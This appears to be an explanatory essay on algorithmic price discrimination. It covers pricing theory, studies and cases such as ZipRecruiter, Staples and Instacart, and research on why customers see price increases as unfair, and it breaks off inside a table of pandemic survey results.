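# Fairness of algorithmic price discrimination between customer groups: why price increases seem unfair and what fairness rules cost sellers

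## How a seller sets different prices for different groups

Price discrimination means charging customers different prices for the same product because they differ in what they would pay for it. Cinemas do this when they sell cheaper tickets to students, and drug companies do it when they sell a medicine for less in poorer countries. In algorithmic price discrimination, a program uses customer data to estimate what each kind of customer would pay and sets prices to match.

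If two groups differ in what they would pay, a program that searches for the most profitable prices will tend to charge them different prices, even if nobody programmed it to treat them differently. Many people consider such price gaps unfair, especially when one group pays more than it otherwise would have, and legislators have begun to restrict them. Working out what a restriction costs the seller, and whether customers gain from it, requires some elementary pricing theory.

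### The best price for one group

A customer's *willingness to pay*, or *valuation*, is the highest price she would pay for a product. If she values it at 70, she would buy it at 60 but not at 80. A *demand curve* shows how many people would buy at each price.

Suppose a seller has two groups of 1,000 customers each. Valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 100 in group A, and between 0 and 140 in group B. At a price of 50, half of group A buys, and each further increase of 1 loses the seller ten more buyers from that group. Economists call this linear demand because the demand curve is a straight line. The *marginal cost*, which is what the seller spends to supply one more unit, is 20 for both groups. The example follows a model used to study fair pricing in *Price Discrimination with Fairness Constraints* (Cohen, Elmachtoub and Lei, 2022).

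*Revenue* is the price times the number of units sold, and *profit* is revenue minus the cost of those units. Write *b* for the highest valuation in a group, *c* for the marginal cost and *p* for the price. The share of the group that buys is (b − p)/b, so the profit per member of the group is

(p − c) × (b − p)/b.

Suppose the seller raises the price by a tiny amount. It gains that amount from everyone who still buys, a share of (b − p)/b. It also loses some buyers, a share of 1/b for each unit of increase, and with each of them a margin of p − c. At the best price the gain and the loss cancel, so b − p = p − c, which gives

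p = (b + c)/2.

At that price the share who buy is (b − c)/2b.

For group A the best price is (100 + 20)/2 = 60. Four hundred people buy, the seller earns 40 on each, and profit is 16,000. At a price of 59 or 61, profit would be 15,990. For group B the best price is (140 + 20)/2 = 80, at which 42.9% of the group buys and profit is about 25,714. Total profit is about 41,714. The top valuation in group B is 40 higher than in group A, but the price is only 20 higher, and a slightly larger share of group B buys.

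Buyers gain as well. *Consumer surplus* is willingness to pay minus the price paid, summed over everyone who buys. Group A's buyers are willing to pay between 60 and 100, or 80 on average, so at a price of 60 their surplus averages 20 each and totals 8,000. *Social welfare* is the seller's profit plus consumer surplus.

| | Group A | Group B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best price | 60 | 80 | |
| Share who buy | 40% | 42.9% | 41.4% |
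| Profit | 16,000 | 25,714 | 41,714 |
| Consumer surplus | 8,000 | 12,857 | 20,857 |
| Social welfare | 24,000 | 38,571 | 62,571 |

Some people who don't buy the product would have paid more than it costs to supply. Group A contains 400 such people, with valuations between 20 and 60. Selling at 30 to one who values the product at 50 would leave both buyer and seller better off. But the seller cannot tell who these people are, and offering 30 to the whole group would lose it too much money on the 400 who already pay 60.

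### Degrees of price discrimination

Economists sort price discrimination into three degrees, which *Personalised Pricing* (Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) illustrates with everyday examples. Under first-degree discrimination, each customer pays her full willingness to pay, so the seller takes the whole surplus. No seller can know each customer's valuation that precisely, and economists mostly use the idea as a theoretical limit. Under second-degree discrimination, the price depends on the quantity. A large box of cinema popcorn, for example, costs less per gram than a small one. Customers sort themselves by what they choose, so the seller needs no information about them. Third-degree discrimination, or *group pricing*, means charging different prices to different groups, such as students and everyone else. The prices of 60 and 80 above are another example.

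*Personalized pricing*, which critics and some laws call surveillance pricing, sets each customer's price using data about that person. Dubé and Misra (2022), in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, class it as a very fine-grained kind of group pricing rather than first-degree discrimination, because two customers with the same recorded characteristics get the same price even if one would pay much more than the other. The groups can be tiny, since thirty yes-or-no facts about each customer are enough to define more than a billion groups.

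*Dynamic pricing* changes the price for everybody over time as supply or demand changes, as when an airline charges more for the last seats on a plane. Customers find it hard to tell apart from personalized pricing. If a traveller returns to an airline's website and finds a higher fare, more seats may have sold, or the airline may have noticed that she has searched for that flight before and is probably serious about buying.

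Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius give three conditions for price discrimination to work. The seller must be able to tell customers apart. It must have enough market power to charge more than marginal cost, since otherwise a rival would undercut the higher price. And resale must be impractical or forbidden. If group A could buy at 60 and resell to group B at 70, hardly anyone in group B would pay the seller's price of 80. Online sellers often meet all three conditions. They hold detailed data, some have locked-in customers, and customers can't resell plane tickets issued in their own names.

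Prices can also differ because some customers cost more to serve. A lender charges more to a borrower who is more likely to default. Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Fairness, Welfare, and Equity in Personalized Pricing*, call this risk-based pricing, in contrast to value-based pricing, which depends on willingness to pay. In the example, both groups cost 20 per unit, so the whole price gap comes from willingness to pay.

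### From customer data to a price

The seller in the example knows both demand curves, but real sellers have to estimate theirs. Cohen and colleagues therefore describe pricing as two steps, predicting valuations and then choosing prices. An automated system does both using data about customers.

For its *Surveillance Pricing 6(b) Study* (2025), the US consumer-protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), collected documents from six firms that supply pricing tools or advice, including Mastercard and McKinsey. Its staff found tools that could draw on a shopper's location, purchase history, device and browsing, including mouse movements and how much of a video the shopper watched. Some tools combine these data into a profile of each person and sort the profiles into segments. A seller can then charge segments different prices without changing the listed price. In one of the staff's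 hypothetical cases, a pharmacy sends a discount code to occasional shoppers but not to regular customers, because it infers that the regular customers would buy anyway. The findings are preliminary, and some of the firms objected to the suggestion that their tools set individual prices.

A seller cannot tell from customer profiles alone what each customer would pay. As Kallus and Zhou point out, a seller observes only whether a customer bought at the price offered, and someone who buys at 60 might have been willing to pay 61 or 600. To estimate a demand curve, the seller has to vary the price. Online platforms commonly do this by showing a few price levels to randomly chosen groups of users and keeping the one that performs best. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Personalized Policy Learning through Discrete Experimentation* that this ignores the levels in between and the differences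 among users, and they fit a model that estimates both. They tested it on cash rewards for posting videos on a social media platform, not on prices. When they hid one reward level from the model, its estimate of that level's effect was off by 2.25% on average, compared with 7% to 44% for other methods.

Dubé and Misra used a complete system of this kind at ZipRecruiter, a website that charges employers a monthly fee to find job applicants. In 2015 the fee for small firms was $99. Before seeing a price, each new firm filled in a form with details such as its location, the type of job and the benefits it offered. The researchers turned the answers into 133 yes-or-no variables. For about a month, the site showed each of 7,867 new firms a price chosen at random from ten prices between $19 and $399. The share of firms that signed up was 36% at $19, 24% at $99 and 11% at $399.

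The researchers used these results to estimate the probability that a firm with given characteristics buys at a given price. In their model, each characteristic could affect both a firm's overall likelihood of buying and how sharply that likelihood fell as the price rose. With so many variables and fewer than 8,000 firms, a model can easily fit random noise instead of real patterns, so they used LASSO, a method that drops variables that add little to the predictions. They repeated the estimate 100 times on reweighted data to see how much the results varied.

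The next step is optimization. For a customer with characteristics *x*, write D(p | x) for the predicted probability of buying at price *p*. The system picks the price that maximizes

(p − c) × D(p | x),

the margin times the chance of a sale. For somebody known only to belong to group A, a price of 50 gives 30 × 50% = 15, a price of 70 gives 50 × 30% = 15, and 60 gives 40 × 40% = 16, which is the earlier solution again. ZipRecruiter's marginal cost was close to zero, so the system in effect maximized revenue. The best single price for all firms came out at $327. The personalized prices ran from $126 to $6,292 with a median of $277, and by the model's estimate they would raise revenue per prospective customer by 19% over the single price.

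ZipRecruiter's managers would not go above $499, partly for fear of annoying customers. In a second trial, on new firms and with that cap in place, the old $99 price brought in $22.57 per prospective customer, a single price of $249 brought in $37.79, and personalized prices brought in $41.59, close to the model's prediction of $41.05. Most of the improvement came from raising the $99 price, which had been far too low. The further gain from personalizing was smaller and less certain, and the researchers put the probability that it was real at 87%.

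The seller can feed each purchase or refusal back into the model before setting the next price. It has to keep varying some prices, because a system that charged only its current best guess would gather no evidence about the alternatives. The FTC staff found tools that revise their recommendations on schedules ranging from once a month to once a minute. Several vendors described revenue gains of 2% to 5%, well below the estimate for ZipRecruiter, although vendors have an incentive to report large gains.

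### Who gains and who loses

Economists tend to view price discrimination more favourably than the public does. According to Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius, their main argument is that it lets a seller recover its fixed costs while still serving people who could not afford a single price for all. Kallus and Zhou add that the groups that value a product most are usually richer, so richer customers in effect subsidise the lower price that brings poorer ones in. But people in a poor neighbourhood may also be willing to pay a high price if there is no competing shop nearby.

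Dubé and Misra use an example to show that charging groups different prices can help or hurt consumers overall, depending on how the seller divides them. Six customers value a product at $1, $2, $3, $4, $5 and $6. Costs are negligible, but they lead the seller to choose the higher price when two prices bring in the same revenue. The best single price is $4, at which three people buy, the seller earns $12 and consumer surplus is $3. If the seller can separate the customers into {1}, {2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, it charges $1, $2 and $4. Everybody buys, profit rises to $17 and consumer surplus rises to $4. If the seller can only separate them into {1, 2, 3, 4} and {5, 6}, it charges $3 and $5. Profit is then $16, and consumer surplus falls to $2.

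At ZipRecruiter, an estimated 63% of firms would pay less under personalized pricing than under the best single price of $327, and these tended to be the smaller firms. Total consumer surplus would still fall by 25%, because a minority would pay much more. Buyers would lose about $24 per prospective customer, while the seller would gain less than $8. With the $499 cap, buyers would lose about $2 and the seller would gain about $3. Even without the cap, personalized pricing did better than the single price on welfare measures that give extra weight to customers with little surplus, so whether it is an improvement depends partly on how much one cares about distribution.

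When a seller has no competitors, price discrimination can raise social welfare only if it raises the total number of units sold. *Price Discrimination and Revealed Consumer Welfare* (Thereze and Vaidya, 2026) credits this general result to Schmalensee and Varian in the 1980s. Unequal prices let some people buy the product while others who value it more go without, and only extra sales can make up for that. In the running example, where group A pays 60 and group B pays 80, a member of A who values the product at 65 buys it, while a member of B who values it at 75 does not.

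Total welfare can rise only if sales rise, but higher sales do not guarantee higher welfare or show whether consumers are better off. Thereze and Vaidya therefore take sales records of prices and quantities from before and after a seller splits its market, assume that it chose the most profitable prices both times, and calculate the largest and smallest changes in consumer surplus that fit the data. If both are gains, consumers gained. If one is a gain and the other a loss, it is unclear whether consumers gained, and a regulator would need a fuller study of demand.

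Customers do better when they have a say in which group they belong to. Kuang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategy-proof Market Segmentation against Price Discrimination*, analyse a market in which people choose their group before the seller sets prices. Once nobody can gain by switching groups, the seller earns exactly what it would from a single price, and no customer is worse off than under that price. The seller can no longer sort people against their will, which removes the first condition for price discrimination.

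If several sellers can each cut prices for the customers most likely to switch, personalized pricing may start a price war that benefits consumers. In *Personalized Pricing and Competition*, Rhodes and Zhou (2024) find that consumers gain when most people in the market would buy from some seller anyway, but sellers gain when many people go without. They also find that when only some sellers can personalize prices, consumers can end up worse off than if all or none could. Competition protects loyal customers less. In *The Welfare Limits of Market Segmentation with Captive Consumers*, Tekdir (2026) studies two sellers that each have some customers who would never consider the other, and shows that, for any given level of industry profit, consumers do worst when the data perfectly separate these loyal customers from those who shop around.

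## How price gaps between groups arise in practice

The seller in the running example knows which customers belong to group A and which to group B, but many sellers have no record of a customer's race or income, or deliberately keep that information out of their pricing software. Price gaps between groups can arise anyway, because the other data used to set prices differ between the groups.

### Proxies

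A *proxy* is data, such as a postcode, that helps predict which group a customer belongs to. Suppose the seller knows only which of two districts each customer lives in. The north has 800 members of group A and 200 of group B, and the south has 200 of A and 800 of B. The most profitable price is 60 for A and 80 for B. In a mixed district it lies between the two, closer to the larger group's price, at about 63 in the north and 75 in the south. Everyone in a district faces the same price, but the average price is about 65 for members of A and 72 for members of B. The gap is 7, compared with 20 if the seller could charge each group its most profitable price. It would widen if the seller had data that separated the groups better.

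As Kallus and Zhou point out, charging the same price to everyone with the same recorded characteristics does not equalize average prices between groups whose characteristics differ. Attribute-blind pricing, which does not use the group label, can therefore leave much of a price gap in place.

The Princeton Review, a US test-preparation company, used to ask visitors for their ZIP code before quoting a price for online tutoring. In 2015, Vafa, Haigh and two other Harvard students entered 33,000 ZIP codes and found three different prices (*Price Discrimination in The Princeton Review's Online SAT Tutoring Service*). Larson, Mattu and Angwin at ProPublica repeated the search and matched the prices to census data (*Unintended Consequences of Geographic Targeting*). The most expensive package cost $6,600 in some areas and as much as $8,400 in others.

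Asian people were 1.8 times as likely as others to live where the tutoring company charged one of the higher prices. People in high-income areas were about twice as likely as others to face a higher price, but income does not appear to fully explain the gap for Asian residents. Their ratio was 2.2 among areas below the national median income and 1.4 among areas above it. These figures describe who lives in each area, and the families who looked for tutoring may have been a different mix.

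The company told ProPublica that its prices reflected the costs of running its business and the competition in each market, and that any difference in impact was "incidental". The findings don't contradict this. The company set prices by the ZIP code a customer entered, without profiling individuals, and that was enough to produce a racial gap in prices.

### Nearby competition

How much a customer will pay one seller depends on what other sellers charge. A member of group B who values the product at 120 won't pay 80 for it online if a shop down the road sells it for 70, but a customer with no such shop nearby might.

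In 2012 the Wall Street Journal found that Staples, an office-supplies chain, showed different online prices to customers in different locations. According to WORLD's *Only deal in town*, the reporters simulated visits to the Staples website from more than 42,000 ZIP codes and recorded the price of the same stapler each time. Some visitors saw $15.79 and others $14.29. Staples gave discounts to customers within about 20 miles of a rival's store, and VentureBeat reported that this was the biggest single factor. According to mathbabe's *Staples.com rips off poor people* (2013), a blog post that quotes the Journal's figures, prices varied for about a third of the more than 1,000 products tested. The higher and lower prices differed by about 8% on average, and distance to a rival appeared to explain over 90% of the pattern.

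Lower-income customers paid more on average, which Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius describe as an unintended by-product of basing prices on competition. The 8% is the difference between the discounted and the full price, so the gap in average prices between richer and poorer customers must have been smaller. For example, if 60% of poorer customers and 40% of richer ones had paid the full price, the gap would have been about 1.6%. The blog's author also suspected a racial gap, because US neighbourhoods are so segregated, but had no data on it.

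Retailers named in the investigation said that their online prices mirrored the differences between their physical stores and reflected local costs, according to IRE's *WSJ finds websites base varying prices, offers on user data*, a note from an association of investigative journalists. A pattern that tracks rivals' stores this closely looks mostly like a response to competition, though remote areas may well cost more to serve. Like The Princeton Review, Staples set prices by ZIP code rather than personal histories, but its prices were higher in poorer areas, while The Princeton Review's were higher in richer ones.

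### Search effort and urgency

Customers who compare few sellers, or who need something today, will accept higher prices, and software can guess both from their behaviour. In one example from the FTC staff study of January 2025, a retailer could infer that a shopper who picks fast delivery for infant formula is a rushed parent who cares less about price. In another, a car dealership notes that someone using its in-store kiosk seems to be a first-time buyer, who may know less about the options, and promotes particular financing rates to that person. A group whose members have less time to shop around, or less experience of a product, would then pay more.

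A seller can also leave prices unchanged and vary which products customers see first. Researchers call this *steering*. *Measuring Price Discrimination and Steering on E-commerce Web Sites*, an early academic audit, tested for both steering and price discrimination. In an example from FTC staff, software classifies a shopper as a new parent and puts expensive baby thermometers at the top of the search results. Two groups could then spend different amounts on average even though each thermometer has the same price for everyone.

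These FTC cases are all hypothetical. The staff wrote them to illustrate what the tools could do, and none has a measured price gap.

### Cost, risk and prediction errors

Some price gaps reflect cost or risk instead of willingness to pay, as in insurance and credit. The FTC's *Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026) sets those two apart from other products. If two groups' valuations both run from 0 to 100, but serving a member costs 20 in the first group and 40 in the second, the pricing formula from the running example gives 60 and 70 as the most profitable prices. An outsider who saw only those prices couldn't easily tell that the gap came from cost, and might conclude that the seller thought the second group was willing to pay more.

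In lending, the price of a loan can depend on both a rate sheet and a loan agent. The rate sheet lists the interest rates for each level of risk, and the agent uses it to make the customer an offer. Kallus and Zhou write that concern about discrimination in lending often centres on the agents' offers, partly because some customers are better prepared to negotiate than others. A fair test for discrimination therefore has to compare borrowers with the same risk.

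Sellers have to estimate risk and demand, and their estimates can be less accurate for one group than for another. Suppose the software estimates group A's highest valuation at 110 when it is really 100. The formula then gives a price of 65 instead of 60. The seller's profit from the group falls by 1.6%, from 16,000 to 15,750, while the group's consumer surplus falls by 23%, from 8,000 to 6,125. Small price changes around the profit-maximizing price barely affect profit, so the seller may not notice an error that costs customers a good deal.

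Errors can lower a price as well as raise it, so they raise a group's average price only if the increases outweigh the decreases. That might happen if the software had data on few members of group A and filled the gaps with data from the richer group B. Requiring the software to be equally accurate for both groups doesn't reliably help. In *Learning Fair Demand Models*, Elmachtoub, Kim and Tan (2026) study a seller who estimates linear demand for two groups and then sets the most profitable prices. They find two ways to equalize the estimation errors, one of which raises consumer surplus while the other lowers it.

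An outside researcher would need both the seller's model and the true demand to measure this route, and the closest evidence comes from credit. Kallus and Zhou review an empirical study of machine-learning models that predict default and so determine interest rates. Richer models gave more people access to credit, but they also spread out the rates that minority borrowers faced, which made the price burden heavier. Better prediction can therefore either widen or narrow a price gap.

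### Random tests that look like personalized prices

The most publicised cases of online price differences turned out to be experiments. In September 2000, Amazon customers noticed that they were being shown different prices for the same DVDs. *Amazon Pays a Price for Marketing Test*, in the Los Angeles Times, describes a customer who checked prices on two computers, one with his Amazon account and one Amazon did not recognise, and found that the price of a single title differed by more than $10. Others saw prices drop after deleting their cookies, the small files websites use to recognise a browser. Amazon seemed to be charging its loyal customers more.

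Amazon (2000) said that it had run a random test and had never set prices by demographics. The test lasted five days and covered 68 titles, with random discounts of 20% to 40%, according to Internet News' *Amazon.com Owns Up to a Mistake*. Amazon refunded 6,896 customers an average of $3.10 each. What the customers saw fits both random pricing and pricing by demographics. If the site drew a price at random for each browser and stored it in a cookie, deleting the cookie could bring a lower price. One person with two computers can show that prices differ, but showing why takes many shoppers of each kind.

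In September 2025 the think tank Groundwork Collaborative, with Consumer Reports and the news outlet More Perfect Union, had volunteers fill identical baskets from the same store at the same time on Instacart, a US grocery-delivery platform. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) reports that 74% of the items had more than one price. For those items, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest difference was 23%. A dozen eggs at one Washington store cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79, depending on the shopper. Whole baskets differed by about 7%.

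The researchers then compared prices by age, race, gender, income and, where they had collected it, past use of Instacart. The differences were small and not statistically significant, which is consistent with the company's account that it assigned customers to prices at random. Under random assignment, individuals pay different prices, but any gap between groups is due to chance. The study had only 193 usable participants, spread over five tests, so it could have missed a small gap.

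The organisations' estimate that the differences could cost a family of four about $1,200 a year is weaker. It applies the 7% to a full year of groceries, so a family would lose that much only if it were in the most expensive group every time. The groups were not consistent even within a single basket, as one shopper with the lowest total had the highest price for peanut butter and carrots.

Fortune's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025) reported that Instacart ended the programme on 22 December 2025. Instacart said that the tests had never used personal data, demographics or supply and demand, and that families shopping at the same store at the same time would now see the same prices. Promotions funded by brands and retailers would continue, however, and the company had earlier told the researchers that brands advertising on the platform may use behavioural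 data to decide on discounts. Two families could therefore still pay different amounts for the same item, and the difference might now depend on data about them.

Random price tests can lead to price gaps between groups even when the tests treat every group alike, because a seller can learn from them how demand differs between groups and then charge the groups different prices.

### Airlines and ride-hailing

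US lawmakers feared that Delta Air Lines' planned AI pricing tools would push each traveller's fare up to a personal "pain point", though nobody has shown that such fares exist. In August 2025 Delta assured them that it would not use AI to personalize fares, according to a Reuters report that Elmachtoub and colleagues cite. AI could also make an airline's ordinary dynamic pricing faster or more precise without using any personal data.

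Ride-hailing is harder still to classify. Uber is known for its dynamic prices, and the FTC notes that a ride can cost more in one neighbourhood than in the next because supply and demand differ. This is not personalized pricing, because anyone requesting the same ride at that moment would face the same conditions. It can still produce a price gap between groups if drivers are scarcer where one group lives. Separating that effect from prices based on a rider's own history would require riders with different histories to request repeated quotes for the same trip at the same moment.

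### How common personalized pricing is

Nobody outside the companies knows how common personalized pricing is. The FTC staff found that the pricing-tool firms it examined worked with at least 250 clients, including grocers, clothing shops, car-rental companies and online casinos. Sellers do buy these tools, but many of the tools set prices for whole stores or choose which products to display, and the staff reached no conclusion about the effect on prices. The commission voted 3 to 2 to release the findings. Ferguson (2025) objected in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* that they rested on hypothetical cases instead of robust facts. He now chairs the agency, which wrote in its 2026 policy statement that the extent of personalized pricing "is not well understood".

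Around 2020, Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius judged that personalized pricing was limited. They suggested that sellers might fear angry customers, lack good enough data, or be personalizing prices without anyone noticing. Lack of data has probably become less of an obstacle since then. A field experiment by Quan and colleagues (2026), cited by Elmachtoub and colleagues, found that sellers with more consumer data discriminated more on price. In the 2016 survey that Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius ran in the Netherlands, 57% of respondents said they had never encountered personalized prices, and about 40% said they had rarely or occasionally. These answers don't settle how common the practice is, because shoppers easily mistake dynamic pricing for personalized pricing and can't report personalized prices they didn't notice.

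Outside audits work best when a seller bases prices on a single, known input. The students could test The Princeton Review with a script because the site asked only for a ZIP code. A script can't test prices that depend on years of purchases and browsing, because it has no history. Researchers then need real people, and *Crowd-assisted Search for Price Discrimination in E-Commerce* (2013) describes an early attempt to enlist them.

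Collecting price quotes from volunteers is slow and wasteful. Groundwork Collaborative and its partners guided volunteers through an hour-long video call so that they would check prices at the same time, because prices change and quotes from different times aren't comparable. The researchers couldn't use the data from 244 of the 437 participants. Some didn't want to open an Instacart account, and others photographed the wrong size of cereal box or shopped at the wrong branch.

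Even a successful audit can miss discounts, since a seller can show everyone the same price and email each customer a different coupon. Auditors have to get each shopper's race or income from a survey or guess it from census data. An audit also doesn't reveal the seller's costs, so auditors can't tell whether a price gap comes from willingness to pay or from differences in risk or expense. Companies hold most of the missing information, and regulators can demand it. In October 2026, the FTC ordered nine companies, including Delta, Uber and Instacart, to explain how they use personal data in pricing (Smalley, 2026, *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay*).

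## Why raising a price is judged unfair

Many objections to price gaps rest on ideas about fairness that people already apply to ordinary price increases, which every customer faces. Suppose the seller in the running example serves only group A and raises the price from 60 to 80. The new price could be the most profitable one either because the highest valuation rose from 100 to 140 or because the cost of supplying a unit rose from 20 to 60. The formula (b + c)/2 gives 80 in both cases, so software that maximizes profit would set the same price. Customers, however, tend to accept an increase that follows a higher cost and resent one that follows higher demand.

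### Dual entitlement

The classic evidence comes from *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1986), which reports telephone surveys of randomly chosen adults in Toronto and Vancouver between May 1984 and July 1985. Interviewers read out a short story about a firm, and respondents rated the firm's action as completely fair, acceptable, unfair or very unfair. The researchers grouped the first two ratings as favourable and the last two as unfavourable. To compare two stories, they put each to a different group of people.

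In the best-known story, a hardware store has been selling snow shovels for $15 and raises the price to $20 the morning after a large snowstorm. Of 107 respondents, 82% called this unfair. In another, a transport mix-up causes a local lettuce shortage, and a grocer who has to pay 30 cents a head more than usual raises his retail price by the same amount. Of 101 respondents, 79% found this acceptable.

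Kahneman and colleagues explained the pattern with a principle they named *dual entitlement*. Customers feel entitled to the *reference price*, the price they regard as normal, and they think the firm is entitled to its usual profit. They therefore consider it unfair for a firm to charge more than the reference price to increase its profit, but fair to do so when something threatens its usual profit. The hardware store gains $5 on each shovel and its customer loses $5. If the wholesale price had also risen by $5, the store would have gained nothing by raising its own price by $5. In the running example, the rise in valuations lifts the seller's profit from 16,000 to about 25,714, while the rise in cost cuts it to 4,000 even after the seller raises the price to 80.

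Respondents accepted that firms could protect their profits even when this hurt customers. Three quarters accepted a landlord's decision to raise the rent to cover higher costs, although the tenant lived on a fixed income and would have to move. But they objected when the seller had not paid the higher cost for the item being sold. When a grocer heard that the wholesale price of peanut butter had gone up and immediately raised the price of the jars he already had, 79% called it unfair.

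Respondents split on whether a firm should pass on its savings, which suggests that people do not simply want prices to follow costs. When a factory that sold tables for $200 kept that price after its cost per table fell by $20, 53% found this acceptable. Dual entitlement allows this because customers still pay the price they are used to. The factory result is less certain than the others, though. In a later survey of 189 US business students, Kalapurakal, Dickson and Urbany described a shop that raised the price of a rug from $200 to $220 when its cost rose by $20. The cost then fell back. On a scale from −3 to +3, the students gave the shop −0.4 for staying at $220 and +2.3 for returning to $200. They had just read that the price used to be $200, so many of them may have taken that as the reference price.

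### Discounts, surcharges and the reference price

People mind a loss more than missing out on a gain of the same size, and this affects which price increases they accept. In two of the Canadian stories, a popular car is in short supply. One dealer has been selling it at the list price and adds $200, which 71% called unfair. Another has been selling it at $200 below the list price and withdraws the discount, which 42% called unfair. Customers pay $200 more in both cases, but anything above the list price feels like a loss, while the end of a discount can feel like missing out on a gain. Kahneman and colleagues predicted that firms would therefore prefer temporary discounts to cuts in the list price, because a discount is easier to reverse.

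Sellers can use the same effect when their prices vary with demand. Heyman and Mellers, in *Perceptions of Fair Pricing*, describe a study by Kimes and Wirtz of golf courses, where early weekend starting times are the most popular. People thought it fair to charge the regular price for early times and take 20% off later ones, but unfair to charge the regular price for later times and add 20% to early ones. Northwest Airlines attracted a hostile headline for charging $10 more for tickets at the airport than online. JetBlue had the same price gap, but its executives insisted that airport customers paid the regular fare and online customers got a discount.

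In 1999 Coca-Cola experimented with a vending machine that charged more on hot days. Customers were furious, and the company said it had no intention of using such machines. Heyman and Mellers suggest that charging regular prices on hot days and offering discounts on cold ones might have caused less anger. That seems plausible given the golf results, but nobody tested it.

A reference price can be the last price a customer paid, the posted price, or what competitors charge. It doesn't have to be a price anyone considers just. Kahneman and colleagues point out that people get used to stable terms, so a price that seemed unfair at first may later become the reference. They also found that people object less to an unjustified increase when competitors have already made one. Disputes are most likely when the buyer and seller use different reference prices.

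*Fair Pricing* (Rotemberg, 2004) retells a newspaper story about a dispute over the price of flashlights. As a hurricane approached Virginia in 2003, a Home Depot store ran out of its $4.97 flashlights. The manager found 1,000 more from another manufacturer and sold them for $4.97 too, until his supervisor noticed that their list price was $11.98 and made him charge that. Some customers complained, and the store went back to $4.97. The supervisor compared the price with the new flashlights' list price, while the customers were presumably comparing it with the price of the old ones.

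People also tend to think in dollar amounts and ignore inflation. In the Canadian surveys, 62% said it was unfair for a company to cut wages by 7% when there was no inflation, but only 22% said it was unfair to raise wages by 5% when inflation was 12%. Workers lose about the same amount of buying power in both cases.

### Shortages and rationing

Most people don't accept that a shortage after a storm forces a shop to charge more for shovels, because the shortage raises what shovels are worth to customers but not what they cost the shop. A shop that sells a shovel for $15 when it could get $20 has an *opportunity cost* of $5. Kahneman and colleagues found that the public expects the shop to bear this cost.

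Many people think raising a price is unfair even when buyers face no hardship. In one hypothetical case, only one grocer has Red Delicious apples during a local shortage and charges 25% more for them, though other varieties are plentiful. Of the people asked, 63% called this unfair. Hardship makes the objection more common. In Maxwell's 1995 survey of 72 students in Florida, 69% thought it unfair to raise prices after an ordinary increase in demand, and 86% thought so when hardship had caused the increase. Houses and paintings are an exception, probably because a buyer who pays a high market price can hope to resell at a high price too.

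Economists reply that somebody has to go without in a shortage, and that the price helps determine who. Suppose the seller in the running example has only 400 units and can't get more, and group A's valuations now run up to 140. At the old price of 60, about 571 people want to buy. At 84, exactly 400 do, and they are the people who value the product most. Their valuations average 112 and total 44,800. If the price stays at 60 and the units go to 400 of the 571 at random, the buyers' valuations average 100 and total 40,000, which is 4,800 less. The lower price also gives other suppliers less reason to bring in more stock.

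But the buyers as a group do better at the lower price. Their surplus is 16,000 at a price of 60 and 11,200 at 84, while the seller takes in 9,600 less. If the buyers need the money more than the seller does, the gain to them might be worth the waste. Kominers and Dworczak (2025), in *A Price Theory of Price Gouging*, build a definition on this. They say that price gouging occurs in a competitive market when a price below the market-clearing level would give higher total welfare, counting an extra dollar as worth more to someone who has less. Their condition is

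R + E × G < 0.

R is the number of units sold times the difference between what an extra dollar is worth to the sellers and what it is worth to the buyers, so it is negative when the buyers are poorer. G is the buyers' total gain from trade at the market-clearing price. E, which measures how strongly supply and demand respond to the price, is the sum of their elasticities (the percentage change in each when the price changes by 1%) divided by the price. E × G is therefore the harm from rationing.

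Say that money is worth 1 per unit to the seller in the example and *w* to every buyer. Supply is fixed, and the demand elasticity at a price of 84 is 1.5. The condition becomes

400 × (1 − w) + (1.5/84) × 11,200w < 0,

which simplifies to w > 2. Holding the price at 60 raises welfare only if money is worth more than twice as much to the buyers as to the seller.

That could happen with hand sanitizer in a pandemic or sandbags in a flood, where poor households have to buy and sellers make windfall profits. Kominers and Dworczak think it is uncommon otherwise. When competition has pushed prices close to cost, a cap mostly causes shortages. They also don't claim that price caps are the best response to gouging when it does occur. Their definition fits emergency laws better than it fits the survey answers. Respondents objected to more expensive apples, which are unlikely to cause much hardship,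 but accepted a rent increase that forced out a poor tenant.

People may object to price increases partly because they haven't thought about supply, but explaining the effects on supply did not persuade most people in one study. Elias, Lacetera and Macis (2022), in *Is the Price Right?*, surveyed 7,612 people in the United States and Canada. Each read about a sudden rise in demand for a product, once with the company raising its price and once with a public authority capping it. When the story left out the effects on supply, 20.7% preferred to let the price rise. When it explained that higher prices could draw in new sellers or move stock to where it was scarce, 43.5% did. In the published version, Elìas, Lacetera and Macis (2026) conclude that a large gap remains between the public's moral views and standard economic reasoning even when the gains in efficiency are explicit.

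Attitudes to surge pricing follow a similar pattern. In *By Fair Means or Foul?*, the British consumer organisation Which? reports on four focus groups with 31 people, held after a row over Oasis concert tickets in September 2024. Participants were fairly tolerant of surge pricing in ride-hailing because it encourages drivers to work at busy times. One also thought drivers faced higher fuel costs in heavy traffic, which amounts to a cost justification. Participants mostly saw changing prices for event tickets as greed. Higher prices can't add seats to a concert. They especially resented prices that rose after they had joined a queue, when they already had a reference price in mind.

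### How well the principle holds up

Researchers repeated the Canadian surveys during the 2020 pandemic, when prices really were jumping. Snir, Levy and colleagues (2024), in *Price Gouging or Market Forces?*, asked 904 people in the United States and 1,043 in Israel about price increases of roughly 30% on goods such as face masks, chicken and Dijon mustard. For each good, respondents were randomly told that demand had risen, that lockdowns had caused supply shortages, or nothing about the reason.

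| Reason given | Unacceptable, US | Unacceptable, Israel |
|---|---|---|
| Supply shortage | 45.7% | 67.5% |
| Higher demand | 56.3% | 82.4% |
| None | 56.9% | 82.3% |

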